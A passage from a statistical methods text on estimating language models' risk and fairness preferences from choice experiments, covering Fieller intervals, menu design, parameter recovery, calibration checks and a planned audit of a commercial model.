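The formula also cannot represent a deliberate offer of 40%. Phi 4 made such an offer and wrote that it balanced fairness with self-interest, but under the formula the offer can only be the result of error. A curved penalty, such as γ(1 − 2p)², would make the best offer 1/2 − 1/(8γ), which is 40% at γ = 1.25. Phi 4 also wrote that offers of 40–50% are commonly accepted. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing, but not in this game. Phi 4's offer may therefore reflect a mistaken belief about the rules as well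 as a preference.

The pie game, the only other game in this part of the paper, could not have supplied the missing information. Its second player chooses which of the two shares to take, so even a selfish first player should divide the pot equally. Cook and colleagues used the game as a benchmark and estimated the preferences from dictator offers alone.

Choices between pairs of fixed payments can separate the three parameters. The first amount in each pair goes to the chooser and the second to the other player.

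| Choice | Effect of the parameters |
|---|---|
| $100 and $0, or $x each | indifferent when γ = 1 − x/100 |
| $50 and $80, or $40 each | indifferent when ω = 1/3 |
| $60 each, or $50 each | log-odds of 10/λ, with λ in dollars |

Varying x shows more about γ than whether it exceeds 0.5. In the second choice, the chooser must give up $10 to avoid being behind, and changing the amounts tests other values of ω. The last choice involves no inequality, so it measures the noise in units of money. Responders' choices in an ultimatum game can also help estimate ω. A responder who rejects $20 out of $100 gives up $20 to avoid being $60 behind, which implies an ω above 1/3.

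These questions would have to keep the player's role constant. In the dictator game, Mistral Small 3.2 recommended offering about 6% when it advised the dictator, but offered about 51% when a prompt describing the game in the third person asked it to play the dictator. Without noise, this implies a γ below 0.5 in one role and above 0.5 in the other, so an estimate from pooled answers would describe neither role.

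### Ratios with a weak denominator

Dividing one coefficient by another removes the unknown scale, which is why earlier sections relied on β and willingness to pay. The ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator could plausibly be zero. This happens to willingness to pay when a language model hardly responds to price, and to β when the model hardly responds to return.

Let r be the size of the risk slope and m the return slope, so that the estimate of β is r/m. Standard software computes its uncertainty with the delta method, which replaces the curved function r/m by a straight line at the estimated values. If the errors in the two slopes are uncorrelated, this gives

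SE(β) ≈ (r/m) · √[(SE(r)/r)² + (SE(m)/m)²]

The straight line is a good approximation only if m stays well away from zero across its likely range. β doubles if m halves and grows without limit as m approaches zero, which a symmetric interval around r/m cannot represent.

An alternative avoids the division. For the true β, the quantity r − βm has an expected value of zero. The analyst can therefore test each candidate value of β by checking whether r − βm lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and keep the values that pass:

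(r − βm)² ≤ 1.96² · [SE(r)² + β² · SE(m)²]

Statisticians call the result a Fieller interval. If the errors are correlated, the bracket also contains −2β times their covariance. The table shows both methods applied to r = 0.00036, with a standard error of 0.00008, and m = 0.039, which is about the return slope of Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate of β is 0.0092 in every row, and only the assumed precision of the return slope changes.

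| Standard error of m | Delta-method 95% interval for β | Fieller 95% set for β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0046 to 0.0139 | 0.0050 to 0.0147 |
| 0.015 | 0.0012 to 0.0173 | 0.0041 to 0.0386 |
| 0.025 | −0.0030 to 0.0215 | above 0.0034, or below −0.0353 |

The two methods nearly agree when the denominator is estimated precisely. In the middle row, the delta-method interval excludes large values of β that are consistent with the data. In the last row, both ends of the interval are wrong. It includes zero, which suggests that the model may be indifferent to risk, even though the risk slope is 4.5 standard errors from zero. It also has an upper limit, but β could be arbitrarily large because the return slope is less than two standard errors from zero. The negative values in the Fieller set correspond to a model that prefers lower returns, and an analyst who rules this out can drop them.

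An unbounded set is a valid result, and it means that the data don't place an upper limit on the ratio. Resampling the menus and taking the middle 95% of the resulting ratios always produces a finite interval, so that interval can't show that the limit is missing. The problem may still be visible in the resampled ratios if some of them are enormous or change sign.

For a logit fit, the analyst can use a related method, the profile likelihood. The analyst fixes β at one value, finds the κ and b that maximize the likelihood, and records the log-likelihood. After repeating this for many values of β, the analyst keeps those whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, the usual cutoff for a 95% interval. This also works when κ has no finite estimate. For the two unanimous menus at the start of this section, with b set to zero, the method gives a range for β of 0.0076 to 0.0167.

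When attributes move together, their slopes can be hard to estimate separately. Suppose that in every menu the portfolio with the higher return also has a higher R, by exactly 60 units for each extra percentage point of return. The log-odds gap is then κ(1 − 60β) times the difference in return. If the fitted slope is 0.2, then κ = 0.25 with β = 0.0033, κ = 0.5 with β = 0.01, and κ = 1 with β = 0.0133 fit equally well. The positive slope shows only that β is below 1/60, or 0.0167.

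Attributes can be hard to separate even when they are not perfectly correlated. If the differences in return and in R have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each slope is about ten times what it would be without the correlation. Typically, both slopes have large standard errors and the two estimates are strongly correlated. The model still predicts choices well on similar menus, so good predictions don't show that the analyst has separated the attributes.

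An experimenter can reduce the correlation between attributes by changing one attribute at a time or by selecting weakly correlated pairs, as Buchanan and Foster did. With real listings, where better rooms usually cost more, researchers may have to assign prices at random.

When the return slope remains weak, the analyst can invert the ratio so that the unit is the attribute the model clearly responds to. In the last row of the table, m/r is 108, so one extra percentage point of return offsets 108 units of R. The Fieller interval runs from about −28 to 296. It is wide but bounded, and it includes zero because the data do not establish that the model values return at all.

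## Designing and testing an estimator that can recover a known preference

Some of the failures in the previous section came from the menus rather than the language model, so a researcher can prevent them before collecting any answers. The researcher can then test the estimation procedure on choosers whose preferences are known. Such tests catch many mistakes, but their precise results make them seem more informative about ordinary language models than they are.

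### Menus for token scores

When token scores are available, the analyst averages out position and fits the remaining score gap to the differences in return (Δμ) and in R (ΔR). The joint precision of the two slopes grows with the determinant

mean(Δμ²) · mean(ΔR²) − [mean(Δμ · ΔR)]²

The algorithm that picked Buchanan and Foster's menus looked for a large value of this quantity, an approach that statisticians call D-optimal design.

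Rescaling both differences so that the largest possible value is 1 shows which mixes of menus give a large determinant. With dominated portfolios left out, the portfolio with the higher return also has the higher R. If every menu has the differences (1, 1), the determinant is 0 and the slopes cannot be separated. If half the menus have differences close to (1, 0) and half close to (0, 1), the determinant is about 1/4. It rises to about 1/3 if the menus are split equally among all three points.

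The software reports a score gap of 8 as exactly as a gap of 0.5, so it doesn't matter here how lopsided the choice is. However, a design made up of extreme menus assumes that the utility formula is equally accurate for large and small differences. The higher κ on random menus suggests that it isn't, so the design should include some ordinary menus as a check.

### Menus for sampled answers

A sampled answer provides less information when one option is much more likely to be chosen than the other. If p is the probability of choosing A, the information weight from the first section, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, a roughly 25-fold drop.

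The best menu also depends on which parameter the analyst wants to estimate. At τ = 1 and without a position effect, the log-odds are z = κ(Δμ − βΔR). The derivative of z is −κΔR with respect to β and z/κ with respect to κ. The information per draw about each parameter is the square of its derivative times p(1 − p). The table gives this information as a percentage of its maximum, with ΔR held constant.

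| Probability of the preferred option | Information about β | Information about κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 75% | 52% |
| 92% | 29% | 100% |
| 99% | 4% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 11% |

Menus near indifference are best for estimating risk aversion, but they provide no information about the utility scale. The analyst needs menus on which the model picks one option about nine times out of ten to estimate the scale.

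A design that works well for token scores can therefore work poorly for sampled answers. If two portfolios have nearly the same R and their returns differ by 16 points, a model with κ = 0.4 picks the better one in 99.8% of draws. The score gap on that menu gives a good measure of κ, but 20 sampled answers would usually all be the same.

For menus near indifference, Buchanan and Foster's formula for the required number of draws simplifies to

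SE(β) ≈ 2 / (κ · |ΔR| · √n)

where n is the total number of draws at τ = 1, with half the menus in each order. With κ = 0.4, differences in R of 1,000 and 1,600 draws, the standard error is 0.000125. With κ = 0.04 it is 0.00125, and the analyst would need 160,000 draws to get back to the original precision. These figures ignore the clustering of draws within menus, which makes the true standard errors larger.

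### Two waves and their catch

Identifying menus near indifference requires an estimate of β, so Buchanan and Foster recommend two waves of menus. The first is broad and balanced and gives rough estimates of the slopes. The second uses more draws per menu and concentrates on menus that those estimates place near indifference, while still varying return and risk independently. They did not use a second wave because they wanted to give all twelve models the same menus.

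However, position decides choices most often when the options are close in utility, as the section on order effects showed, so a second wave that compares such options collects the answers that depend least on content.

A strong position effect also changes which menus are informative. Suppose the position term b is 3. When the two portfolios have equal utility, the model picks the first one in 95% of draws in both orders, and p(1 − p) is only 0.045. When the content gap is 3, content and position cancel in one order, giving an even split, and reinforce each other in the other. The average of p(1 − p) across the two orders is then 0.126, almost three times as high. But nearly all of that information comes from one order, so the estimate depends on knowing b for that menu. If b varies between menus and the analyst assumes it is constant, the error carries over directly to the estimated utility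 difference.

A cautious analyst includes menus at several distances from indifference in the second wave and presents each one in both orders. The analyst should also estimate β separately from each wave. If the utility formula and the position term are right, the two estimates should agree within sampling error.

### Choice sets that guarantee a switch

How much do better menus help in practice? Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, measured this for human-style choices between gambles. Their model gives an amount x the utility x^a, where a below 1 means risk aversion, and turns utility differences into choices with a logit model. (They write α for a and θ for the utility scale κ.)

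Two of their gamble pairs show the problem:

- 18 with a 37% chance or else 41, against 8 with a 2% chance or else 56
- 27 with a 76% chance or else 47, against 29 with a 12% chance or else 45

A risk-averse chooser with a = 0.8 and κ = 0.12 takes the second gamble in 74% of choices from the first pair and 63% from the second pair. A risk-seeking chooser with a = 1.2 and κ = 0.0188 gives the same percentages after rounding. The two parameters are identified in principle, but no realistic amount of data from these pairs would distinguish the choosers.

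In the simulations, each chooser faced 60 pairs of gambles and had either a = 0.8 or a = 1.2. Olschewski and colleagues set the noise so that choosers picked the gamble with the higher utility about 80% of the time, which is typical of people. They then estimated a and κ by maximum likelihood, and repeated this 10,000 times with each of three sets of pairs. The first set was random. The second, a type common in earlier research, left out pairs in which one gamble dominated the other or the expected values were very unequal. The third contained only pairs for which the preferred gamble changes as a goes from 0.2 to 2.8.

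| Set of pairs | Average error in a | Average error in κ | Estimates of a wrong by more than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 447% | 72% |
| No dominated gambles | 21% | 168% | 42% |
| Guaranteed switch | 12% | 76% | 17% |

An error of more than 0.2 can make a risk-averse chooser look risk-seeking. Requiring a switch cut the average error in a to about a quarter of what it was with random pairs, without using more answers.

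The same rule applies easily to portfolios. A menu's switch point is the difference in return divided by the difference in R. The example menu in the first section does little to distinguish the twelve models, because its switch point of 0.0167 is above all their estimates of β. Menus with switch points spread between about 0.002 and 0.012 would distinguish them better.

Even with good pairs, the estimates of a and κ remained strongly correlated. The correlation was −0.68 with random pairs, or −0.90 using ranks, and similar with the other sets. A larger exponent stretches all the utility differences, so a smaller κ predicts the same choices. Comparing κ between choosers with different risk preferences is therefore misleading in this model.

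Olschewski and colleagues tried four ways of standardising utility to remove this link. All four nearly eliminated the correlation and made estimates of κ much more accurate, but none improved the estimate of a. Rescaling expected utilities to run from 0 to 1 brought the error in κ below 30%, but with the guaranteed-switch pairs it raised the error in a from 12% to 26%. Dividing each utility difference by a measure of the gambles' spread worked better, with errors of 24% in κ and 12% in a. A researcher who has a well-chosen set of pairs and is interested only in risk preference can reasonably leave utility unstandardised. Olschewski and colleagues also note that risk preference and consistency are less correlated in models based on mean and variance, so *V* = μ − βR is less exposed to the problem even without standardisation.

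They also compared 60 different pairs with 15 pairs shown four times each. The different pairs estimated both parameters at least as well, including κ, which measures consistency. The simulated choosers followed the formula exactly, so this advantage is separate from the loss that misfit causes through clustering. With 180 guaranteed-switch choices, the average error in a fell to about 5%.

### Simulated choosers

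The Basel simulations are an example of parameter recovery, the simplest test of an estimator. The researcher picks parameter values, simulates choices from them, runs the estimator on those choices and compares the estimates with the original values. This reveals programming errors, uninformative menus and samples that are too small, and it requires no model queries.

An average error near zero can hide errors that cancel out. In Helzner's recovery test of the sensitivity α, the average error was close to zero, but the estimates were too low for the largest true values and too high for the smallest. Bayesian estimates behave this way because the prior pulls them towards its centre. The prior in that test had a median of 1, with 90% of its probability between about 0.2 and 5. For the insurance claims given to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Helzner switched to a prior with a median of about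 20. A recovery test should use parameter values in the range the researcher expects from the actual model, because accurate recovery at α = 1 is little evidence of accurate recovery at α = 50.

Recovery tests are usually limited by using the same formula to generate and analyse the data. The Basel study did this deliberately, to isolate the effect of the design. An estimator for language models also has to work when their choices violate its assumptions. A harder simulation would add a position term that changes with the menu's average risk, a different κ for each wording and a random misfit for each menu. If the 95% intervals then contain the true β in only 70% of the simulations, they are too narrow for real use.

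### Calibration one parameter at a time

Simulation-based calibration extends parameter recovery to the whole posterior distribution of a Bayesian estimator. The researcher draws true parameter values from the prior, simulates choices, fits the model and ranks each true value by counting how many posterior draws fall below it. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. If the posterior is too narrow, very low and very high ranks occur too often, and if it is biased, ranks toward one end occur too often.

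Helzner ran 999 such simulations and found no sign of miscalibration for sensitivity, beliefs or utilities. Yet the same choices could not separate beliefs from utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Both results can hold because calibration tests whether the stated uncertainty is right, and a very wide posterior can be well calibrated.

In the extreme case, an estimator could ignore the choices and return the prior. It would still pass, because the true value and the posterior draws would come from the same distribution and all ranks would be equally common. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) recommends also ranking the likelihood of the simulated data. The true parameters usually make the data more likely than random draws from the prior do, and in the paper's simulations this additional check exposed the error after a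 handful of repetitions.

Smaller omissions are harder to catch. When the software ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the full data set showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the missing point alone showed the problem fairly quickly. In a choice experiment, a parser might lose the answers to one wording or one order, so it makes sense to rank the likelihood separately for each wording and each order.

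However, adding the likelihood would not reveal Helzner's problem. Helzner suggests a rank test for several parameters jointly, but a correct posterior gives uniform ranks for any quantity, including joint ones. The test could therefore find an error in the joint posterior, but detecting a lack of information requires comparing the posterior with the prior, as in the previous section.

### A language model trained to a known utility

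A third kind of test replaces the simulated chooser with a real language model. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned models to choose on behalf of 100 agents, each with set weights on the attributes of the options. The trained models then made 50 new choices per agent at temperature zero, and a logistic regression on those choices estimated the weights to compare with the set ones. As with the hotel choices at temperature zero, only the relative weights can be compared.

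Buchanan and Foster used token scores instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose β was originally 0.0091, towards two targets. The training objective penalised the distance between the model's score gap and the gap implied by κ(Δμ − β · ΔR). It also penalised probability on tokens other than the letters, unequal treatment of identical portfolios, position effects in mirrored menus, and odds that changed when a dominated third portfolio was added. They then ran the estimator on menus not used in training.

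| Target β | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.000081 to 0.000093 | 4.3 standard errors |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.004527 to 0.004593 | 3.5 standard errors |

Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence interval implied by Buchanan and Foster's standard errors, although they report that both lie within it. Rounding is too small to explain the difference.

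The estimates are still very accurate for practical purposes. Between portfolios whose R differs by 1,000, the errors amount to 0.013 and 0.06 percentage points of return. But the discrepancy has two possible causes. The standard errors may be too small, or the training may have stopped slightly short of its target, in which case the estimator correctly measured a model with a slightly different β. This test cannot distinguish the two, because the researcher knows the trained model's target parameters but not its actual ones. A simulated chooser avoids this problem because its true parameters are known.

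The success shows that the estimator reads the right tokens, handles signs and mirrored menus correctly, and responds when the preference changes. It doesn't validate the estimates for untrained models, because the training removed the difficulties that make those estimates doubtful. The training objective pushed the score gaps towards the same formula that the estimator fits. As a result, return and risk explained over 99% of the variation in the trained models' gaps, compared with 89% for the original Llama. The training also nearly eliminated the position effect. An estimator that handled misfit or position effects badly could therefore still pass this test.

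Nor did the test cover the method that Buchanan and Foster use for commercial models, which works from sampled answers.

An estimator can recover β accurately from two-option menus even when the recovered utility does not carry over to menus of three. Buchanan and Foster first trained their models without the full set of penalties, and the estimates still matched both targets to four decimal places. But in the version with the lower target, adding a dominated portfolio shifted the odds between the other two by the equivalent of at least two percentage points of return.

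A more demanding test would use a model trained to have known complications as well as a known β. The researcher could install a position effect that grows with risk, a different κ in each of two wordings, or a utility that drops sharply for large losses. The estimator would pass if it recovered β in the first two cases and its checks flagged a poor fit in the third.

### An audit with 16,000 answers

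Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the risk aversion of a commercial model that provides no token probabilities. The analyst can collect 16,000 answers, enough for 400 menus, each in both orders, with 20 draws per prompt. Buchanan and Foster used the same numbers for their commercial models, but this audit allocates the answers differently.

The analyst fixes a dated model version, a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1, the labels A and B in that order, and a one-letter answer without reasoning. Each request starts a new session. The analyst varies the return difference, the difference in R, the order of the portfolios, and the wording. Each menu appears in only one of four wordings with the same content, and in both portfolio orders.

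The first wave has 240 menus, 60 per wording, with switch points spread over the plausible range of β. The analyst sets aside 10 menus per wording to test predictions and fits the rest. The second wave has 160 menus, 40 per wording, at several distances from the estimated point of indifference. Together, the two waves give 90 fitted menus, or 3,600 answers, for each wording.

For menu m in wording w, the log-odds of answering A are

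s · [κ(w) · (Δμ − β(w) · ΔR) + e(m)] + b(w) + c(w) · R̄(m)

where s is 1 in the original order and −1 in the mirrored one, and Δμ and ΔR always refer to the original order. The term e(m) is the misfit of the menu, with a mean of zero and a variance that the analyst estimates. R̄(m) is the average R of the two portfolios, so c(w) lets the position term change with the menu's risk. The design cannot separate the effect of being listed first from the effect of the letter A, and it says nothing about answers that follow written reasoning.

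Before sending any requests, the analyst simulates the whole audit with β between 0.002 and 0.012, κ between 0.04 and 1.5, and position terms up to 3. If the intervals miss the true β in much more than 5% of the simulations, the design or the estimator has to change.

The analyst also decides in advance how much error is acceptable. Here the tolerance is 0.001 in β, which corresponds to one percentage point of return when the portfolios' R differs by 1,000. Another user might choose a different tolerance, but choosing it after seeing the results would make the rules below meaningless. A difference between estimates counts only if it exceeds both the tolerance and sampling error.

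| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval for β extends more than 0.001 from the estimate, or has no upper limit | Report only the range, without a single estimate |
| More than 5% of replies contain no valid letter | Report bounds that allow for the missing answers |
| The two waves give values of β more than 0.001 apart | Withhold β, because the formula fits the two kinds of menu differently |
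| β moves by more than 0.001 when the analyst uses only matched pairs of draws, which cancel each menu's position term | Withhold β, because the position term is wrong |
| Predicted shares on the menus set aside miss by more than 20 points on average (root mean square) | Withhold β, because sampling explains at most about 11 points |
| β differs by more than 0.001 between wordings | Report a value for each wording, but none for the model as a whole |

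A small supplement repeats 30 menus with a dominated third portfolio added to each, in all six arrangements. If the addition shifts the odds between the original two portfolios by the equivalent of more than one point of return, the estimate applies only to two-portfolio menus.

The precision rule alone would exclude some models. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has κ = 0.039, 3,600 answers per wording give a 95% interval of about ±0.0017 when differences in R are 1,000. Narrowing the interval to ±0.001 would take about 10,000 answers per wording, even if answers were not clustered. A model with κ = 0.4 would reach about ±0.0004 with the same 3,600 answers per wording, after allowing for clustering and for less informative menus in the first wave.

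Buchanan and Foster's published results show how strict the other rules are. Of their seven open-weight models, only Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 8B kept β within 0.001 across three wordings. But adding a dominated third portfolio shifted these two models' odds by the equivalent of about 1.8 and 2.4 points of return, respectively, so their estimates would apply only to two-option menus. Both could still fail on the held-out menus, since return and risk explained only 69% of the variation in score gaps on random menus for Gemma and 63% for Qwen.
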